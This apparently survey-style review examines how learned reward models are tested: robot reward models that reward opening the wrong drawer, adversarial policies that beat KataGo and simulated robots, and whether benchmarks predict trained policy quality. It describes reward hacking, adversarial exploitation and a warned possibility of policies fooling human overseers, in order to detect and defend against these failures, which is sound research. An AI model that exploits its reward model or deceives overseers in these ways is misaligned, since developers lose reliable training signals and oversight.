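Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewinding helps with real policy failures by training simulated robots from scratch and saving failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from different stages of training. ReWiND's ranking of these attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order. The correlation dropped to 0.56 when they left rewound videos out of ReWiND's training data.

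An hour of training with ReWiND's scores also raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate from 12% to 68% across five tasks. But a person watched these runs, and the policy received a bonus whenever it really succeeded, so the learned score was only part of its reward.

The results for RoboReward are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three datasets and measured its average error on the five-point scale. Their benchmark includes RoboArena, which contains real attempts by robot policies, scored by people.

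| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures cut the error on the whole benchmark by over 40% and made almost no difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are too narrow and that artificial ones provide the missing variety. But the rest of the benchmark gets its failures from the same relabelling and shortening, with people checking the scores, so much of the improvement is on the kinds of failure that the model trained on. All three models also trained on other RoboArena attempts, so the experiment doesn't measure how well artificial failures would work without any real ones.

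Liang and colleagues measured what genuine failures add to Robometer's training. On videos from robots and scenes outside the training data, they compared how Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts with the correct order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised tau from 0.54 to 0.64. In a smaller simulated experiment, adding 1,929 failed attempts raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92, and policies learned faster when trained with the improved reward model.

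Other evidence suggests that ordinary held-out tests are useful. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained policies against reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between the models' held-out accuracy and the policies' performance. On a real robot, training with RoboReward-8B raised success from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another. Policies trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that did worse on the benchmark, reached 10% and 45%. Those trained with rewards from a person reached 75% and 90%.

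These comparisons measured only task success, so they would miss a failure that becomes more common while success improves. Liang and colleagues found signs of such a failure when they trained a robot with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate reached 55%, compared with 85% with Robometer.

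### When shortened videos are enough

Artificial failures can prevent reward hacking if they resemble the failures the policy would find. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled the attempt a success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

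They then took three demonstrations of each simulated task and cut each one at every frame, which gave many clips of unfinished attempts. A second vision-language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction, and they kept the versions that made the first model score these clips more accurately. On a can-moving task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes that the first model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Gumbsch and colleagues measured both changes on the clips they had used to choose the instruction, so the results are probably better than they would be on new clips.

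Policy training gives stronger evidence. With the rewritten instructions, policies did better in simulation and on a real robot putting a lid on a pot, where the success rate was about 20% higher after 100 attempts. Shortened demonstrations worked here because the policy had been earning false rewards for unfinished attempts, but such demonstrations contain no examples of a robot doing the right thing to the wrong object.

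### Human rankings of real attempts

Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on real attempts from RoboArena, where people had scored each attempt from 0 to 100. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment. The second, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate progress. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model trained further on progress labels. They measured how accurately each model ranked pairs of attempts at the same task.

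The three models agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to 52 to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the decline may be because two attempts at a difficult task may differ only slightly in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

In one of Tian and colleagues' own recordings, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot knocked the bowl with the lid, but all three models kept raising their scores because the lid was approaching the table. Tian and colleagues argue that rewound videos cannot represent this kind of failure. After a mistake, a robot acts on what it sees next, so its later movements can look quite different from a success played backwards.

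Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use. GVL improved by about 10% on tool use and pouring when each failure also came with a score for every moment of the video. No such scores existed, so they asked GVL to score pairs of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether failures at one task help with another.

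One objection is that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of accidents from the web. But GVL, which relies entirely on such general training, did no better than the others on the hardest tasks. Another objection is that cameras don't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the attempts well without those signals.

None of the policies in RoboArena had trained against these three reward models, so their failures are random in the sense used here. They are more realistic than rewound videos, but they can't show what a policy would do if it were optimizing the score.

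### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained policies against Robometer and RoboReward. In their main simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot doesn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper one out by more than 20 millimetres. The simulator records where the drawers are, so these labels don't depend on either reward model.

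The initial policy had learned only from demonstrations. It was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In each training run, it made 5,040 attempts, and PPO adjusted it to raise Robometer's final estimate of the probability of success. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy in the same way, but with the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer's opening as the reward. They evaluated every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

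They also ran several of the trained policies on a real robot arm without further training. The table shows the results of 120 attempts for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real | Wrong object, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
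| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, and both rose in all five runs. Training on the simulator's measurement raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Both sets of policies ended about equally far from the initial policy in KL divergence, so a larger change in one set doesn't explain this difference.

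On the real robot, wrong-object failures nearly tripled after training on Robometer. The difference from the control was 14.2 points, but the interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, because there were so few attempts.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second initial policy and a different drawer layout, and compared each attempt before and after training on Robometer. Across five runs, only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, whether right or wrong.

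Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening, but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", its scores fell to almost zero. But when they changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

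Robometer's training data may explain this. Videos from two different tasks often differ in the action or the scene, so the model can match a video to its instruction without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training on failures where the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

### How a good average hid the error

Before training, Robometer had looked accurate even on the policy's own attempts. Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 on 512 attempts by the initial policy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

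That figure combines two very different results. If wrong-object failures make up a share $q$ of all failures, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = q \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-q) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}},$$

where each term on the right compares successes with one kind of failure. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $q$ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, and

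$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

The overall AUROC depends mostly on the many attempts in which the robot achieved little, which are easy to recognize as failures. It would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, and 0.93 if Robometer had separated the two perfectly.

All of these failures came from the policy itself, so collecting real failures is not enough to fix the test. The tester also has to look at each kind of failure separately.

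### Predicting the failure before training

The exponential tilt, which reweights the initial policy's attempts by $e^{r/\beta}$, predicts which outcomes will become more common. We can make a rough calculation by assigning every attempt the average score for its outcome and setting $1/\beta = 1$. We can derive the average for other failures from the published averages for successes, wrong-object failures and all attempts.

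| Outcome | Initial share | Average Robometer score | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 23% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.61 | 18% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 58% |

Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because their score is far above the overall average of 0.32.

Luo and colleagues made a more exact version of this calculation, using each attempt's own score and choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in reward during training. It predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The tilt leaves out any new behaviour that training produces, which may be why it underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

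Stronger optimization can reverse the gain in success. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only a small selector to choose one of 24 noise sequences as the policy's starting point. In one run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Across the drawer settings with Robometer, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average wrong-object score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures.

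The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it mostly did so instead of stacking the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores for these two outcomes. They made predictions for three arrangements before training.

- With the target in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55. They predicted more wrong-object stacks, which rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.
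- With those two cubes swapped, the decoy averaged 0.52 and the target 0.73. They predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.
- With the target back in the first position and training on both nearly red and blue decoys, the policy had to make one choice of position for both colours. Averaged over the two, Robometer favoured the target's position. They again predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

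This gives developers a check to run before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. Then they compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, developers should expect more of them.

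The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, versus 5,040 for each training run. Without a simulator, people can label the attempts from video. On the real robot, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's attempts, so the check would have raised a warning there too.

Its prediction was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues fully trained a policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The studies share a few initial policies and mostly use Robometer, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests.

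The tester also has to judge correctly which attempts compete. In the second stacking arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. If Luo and colleagues had used the drawer comparison there, they would have predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, but training eliminated them.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check raises a warning, developers need to change the reward. Luo and colleagues found a way to do this in simulation without labels. After each attempt, they copy the simulator's state, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the video again. Robometer then scores the new video. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new video shows that drawer closed, and the robot appears to have achieved little.

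On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, similar to the results of training on the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained with the new reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

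Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the videos without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the improvement came from returning the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, didn't work on the drawer task. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer, and training under this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

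This repair requires a simulator that can restore the whole scene. It also assumes that the instruction names every object that should move, which an instruction such as "tidy the table" doesn't do.

The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real robot attempted only the drawer task. In both tasks, the initial policy already made wrong-object errors fairly often. Half of the stacking demonstrations showed the robot stacking the decoy. If a policy made such an error only once in 10,000 attempts, a check of 512 attempts would probably contain no examples to score.

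Someone also has to define each kind of failure before running the check. Luo and colleagues looked for robots that act on the wrong object. In the drawer task, a robot that knocked something over while opening the right drawer would count as a success, so neither the check nor the success rate would reveal the problem.

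## What do agents trained to beat other agents show about ordinary testing?

Someone had to think of wrong-object failures before anyone could check Robometer for them. In games, testers don't have to think of failures in advance, because the rules determine who has won. Experimenters can train an attacker policy to beat one particular agent, reward it only for winning, and then see how it wins. The agent under attack, called the victim in this literature, stays fixed throughout, as a reward model usually does during policy training.

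Early attacks changed the victim's inputs directly. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found optimized changes about ten times as effective as random noise. In later experiments, the attacker chose the victim's starting conditions or controlled its opponent instead of changing its inputs.

### Rare failures under ordinary conditions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell. The researchers compared the expected number of trials needed to find one failure with random starting conditions and with a guided search. The table gives the median for five agents per task.

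| Task | Random trials | Guided trials |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The search uses a second network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide training data for this network, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The search draws many ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails, which is in effect best-of-n applied to test cases. It found a failure of the humanoid agent in 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours.

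The humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, yet a random test of 300,000 episodes would have a 6.5% chance of finding no failure. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell during random testing, so the test couldn't rank them.

A guided search finds failures far more often than they occur in normal use, but testers can correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of a starting condition and $q(x)$ is the probability that the search picks it, the estimated failure rate is

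$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed in trial $t$ and 0 otherwise. A failure from a condition that the search picks 100 times too often counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this correction, 15,000 humanoid trials were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000.

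The search works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent that could still fall.

All these starting conditions came from the ordinary distribution, so a large enough random test would have found the same failures. An opponent, however, can create situations that ordinary play almost never produces.

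### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat simulated robots that compete in pairs. The contests were a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling, and a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, which here meant playing against older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps.

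In the running game, a normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. The attacker stopped the runner 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check whether the runner lost just because it had never seen an opponent on the ground, Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in sumo, though they won as often as 30 to 50% of the time in the penalty shoot-out. So in most of the contests, strange behaviour was harmless unless somebody had optimized it against the victim. The activity inside the victim's network was almost as unusual against the random opponent as against the attacker, so an alarm for unusual activity would have had trouble distinguishing the two.

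Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the opponent's observed position at a typical starting value.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | at most 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed, and hardly ever by physically blocking it.

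The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling. A wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker knelt in the centre of the ring. It beat two of the three victims less often than normal opponents did, and it did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute the four-legged result to the victim having fewer inputs that the attacker can influence, but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

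Training the runners further against the attacker cut its win rate in the running game from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over them.

### How confident was KataGo before it lost?

The simulated robots played worse than people would, so more skilled agents might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo's neural network learns from games against itself to suggest moves and estimate the probability of winning from each position. During play, a tree search uses these outputs to look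 ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The first attacker used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The computer rules KataGo had trained on gave it no points for a large area because some of the attacker's stones were still there.

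In each of 250 of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The attacker's network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%, so a neural network could learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues think KataGo misjudged them because they were so unlike the positions in its self-play games. Such positions are also rare in ordinary games, so an average over those games would hardly reveal the error.

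Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, because losing by passing could look like a technicality. The first attacker then lost every game. They trained a second attacker against this patched version, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It beat the original KataGo 97.3% of the time at 4,096 visits and 72% of the time at 10 million. The second attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. Someone who has played Go for a few months might see how to save the ring, and amateurs easily beat the attacker.

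For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value estimate stayed above 99%. It often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also tried opponents that followed simple rules, such as playing random legal moves, playing along the edges, or mirroring KataGo's moves. Without search, an early KataGo network lost every game to both the random player and the edge player. The final network was much harder to beat this way, and with the ban on passing, it lost only to the mirror player, and very rarely. These tests found a weakness in the early network, but they missed the one that the second attacker exploited.

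More search helped only up to a point. KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions from lost games when it had 500,000 visits instead of the original 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Testing one program against another might therefore miss the weakness, because both can share it.

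### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but a new ring attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated error, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer then added positions from both attacks to the training, but another new ring attack beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

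For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The new attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. The attacker from the last round won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

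The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because the convolutional network might rely too much on local patterns. A ring attack beat the new version 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same flaws.

They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But finding the attacks is difficult, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Even if a program defeats every attack already in the collection, that is only weak evidence that it will defeat a new one.

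### Beyond Go

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to make a four-legged robot's walking controller fail. Developers usually train such controllers with random noise and pushes, and this one had worked well in a robotics competition held underground. The attacker could add errors to the robot's sensed orientation, give it awkward commands and, in simulation, push it. Shi and colleagues kept these attacks within realistic limits and penalized abrupt changes. The attacker still made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground.

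In a simpler simulation, the researchers let an attacker push a walking robot sideways in one direction only. They trained the robot to withstand those pushes, then trained a new attacker that could push either way. The new attacker mostly pushed from the side that the first attacker couldn't use.

An attacker's advantage over random testing may grow with the size of the task. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that removes some of a player's available moves. In simplified poker games, the attacker's advantage over random removal was 2.2 times in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

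Different training can reduce the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in a two-player game, agents trained against varied populations of opponents were harder to exploit than one trained alone, though a trained attacker eventually beat them all more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Attackers won about 1.0 per round against an early version and less against versions trained longer by self-play. Both results are limited to the attackers tested, and a stronger attacker might still win more.

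Training an attacker also takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game settings where an agent fails, without training an attacker.

### Is a reward model in the same position as KataGo?

A reward model doesn't play moves, so its closest counterpart in KataGo is the value estimate. KataGo's search favours moves with high estimates, much as training moves a policy towards high-scoring answers. In the lost games, this led KataGo into bad positions with very high estimates, which are false positives in the sense used for reward models. The attacker got no reward for raising KataGo's estimate, but won by steering the game to where favouring moves with high estimates would fail.

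A policy trained on a reward model needs no second player for this, because it both produces the answer and gains from the score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, calls the relationship inherently adversarial for this reason. It rates the policy's incentive to exploit the reward model as high and its ability to do so as medium, but describes these ratings as subjective.

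Some tests of reward models have the same weakness as self-play. KataGo's value estimate was accurate on the kinds of position KataGo itself produced. Some developers likewise train a reward model alongside a policy and judge the reward model by how well that policy performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that a reward model can pass this test and still fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. They recommend training new policies as part of the test.

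KataGo's misplaced confidence should also worry developers of reward models, because an extreme score on an unfamiliar input is no evidence that the input is good. The final result of a Go game exposes this kind of error, but in training on a reward model it stays hidden unless someone measures the true reward separately.

The attackers' 97% win rate against KataGo is evidence that a serious weakness exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. An attacker gains only when its victim loses, while a policy trained on a reward model can also gain by writing better answers. KataGo's attackers also weren't penalized for playing strangely. The gibberish attacks on reward models are likewise evidence of a weakness, but not that ordinary training would find it.

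Some of the attacks also depend on a long exchange. The ring takes more than a hundred moves to set up, and the attacker can respond to each of KataGo's replies. A reward model scores a finished answer once, so an attacker can't lead it into a mistake step by step. But a policy gets thousands of scored attempts during training, and each score can influence the next attempt.

Testers can only partly apply the masking test to reward models, because a reward model needs the answer as input, while the runner could reach the line without observing its opponent. Testers can instead remove particular features of the answer, as Tiwari and colleagues did by rewording a trained policy's solutions.

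These victims were all frozen while the attackers trained, but developers can update a reward model with fresh labels as the policy changes. The FAR.AI essay warns that the policy may exploit errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well.

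## Do benchmark scores predict what a reward model does to a policy?

Training an attacker, or even an ordinary policy, takes far more compute than scoring a fixed set of answers, so developers often choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a public benchmark. Several groups have tested how well this works by using many reward models to select answers or train policies and comparing the results with the benchmark scores.

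### Whose answers are in a benchmark?

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Its pairs include chatbot answers from earlier benchmarks, correct and buggy versions of programs, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object that benchmark builders often make the worse answer by spoiling the better one or altering the prompt. The resulting errors may differ from those a policy makes by itself.

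*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, mostly with one right and three wrong answers, so guessing scores 25%. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. For some factual questions, the builders told a model to include subtle mistakes. They got off-topic answers by having a model respond to a slightly altered prompt.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from errors that models made on their own. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model. A program can mark each of these answers as right or wrong.

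Nearly all the wrong answers in these benchmarks are random failures, since nobody picked them using the score of the reward model under test. The exception is a test in PPE that takes the answer the reward model scores highest out of up to 32 and records whether it is correct. On a set of programming problems, the top-scoring answers of many reward models got worse once the number of candidates grew large enough. This is still a mild test, because best-of-32 moves at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy.

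### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of learned and true reward. They optimized a policy against every reward model, with best-of-n and with PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the result by

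$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{init}})}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is a policy optimized in the same way against the gold model. If $\pi$ gains 0.6 and $\pi^*$ gains 1.0, the result is 0.6.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak and found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also report a weak link for existing benchmarks.

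The conditions favoured the benchmark. The ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, whereas public reward models also differ in their systematic errors. The policies also answered the benchmark's own prompts. As Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the test prompts, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results steadily weakened.

They also worked out what accuracy would imply under regressional Goodhart alone, with the true reward and the noise both normally distributed. The share $d$ of a selected answer's score that is true reward then depends only on the accuracy $a$. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form:

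$$d = \cos^2(180^\circ \times a).$$

An accuracy of 65% gives a share of 0.21, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90. Under this assumption, two reward models with equal accuracy would lose the same amount to noise, and stronger selection would never lower the true reward.

The best-of-n results didn't always follow this curve. With one reward model as the gold model, the gold score hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every learned reward, although the accuracies were similar.

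In this experiment, taking the test's answers from the policy that developers plan to optimize made the test a better predictor for PPO, raising the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, but a worse one for best-of-n, where the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the compared answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-quality answers.

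### Asking people to judge the trained policies

Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a gold model. They had nine public reward models each label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. They then trained one policy per reward model with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

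The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original language model. On the usual Elo scale, that means the policy would beat the original in about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies were rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than before training. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area.

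RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the ratings. One reason may be that all nine reward models had done well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little. Another may be that developers had tuned their reward models to it. *RewardBench 2* finds that scores on the old and new benchmarks agree more closely for reward models its own team trained than for other developers' models. The paper treats this as a possible sign of such tuning, which would be an example of Goodhart's law applied to a benchmark.

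The 0.77 is uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared dozens of measures against the same nine results. The benchmark was also unusually similar to the setting in which the reward models were used, because the benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final judgments all came from Chatbot Arena.

The policies also had little chance to exploit the reward models, because DPO does not score new answers during training. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may lead to more overoptimization and may require different qualities in a reward model.

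### A high score and the wrong ancestry

The strongest evidence in favour of a benchmark comes from *RewardBench 2*, which used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT. The questions covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Picking the best of 16 moves the policy at most 1.8 nats from where it started.

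The team then used PPO to train the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that did about equally well, close to the 60.3 average of a version trained with DPO.

These results apply to reward models that shared the policy's lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model but were trained differently afterward. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Performance also dropped when a reward model was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run, though lineage had the larger effect. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring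 reward model to their own language model.

The reported PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they can't show whether reward models with equal peak scores would have held up equally well under longer training.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. If every answer the policy is likely to generate gets nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the order is correct.

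Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. Dividing this variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

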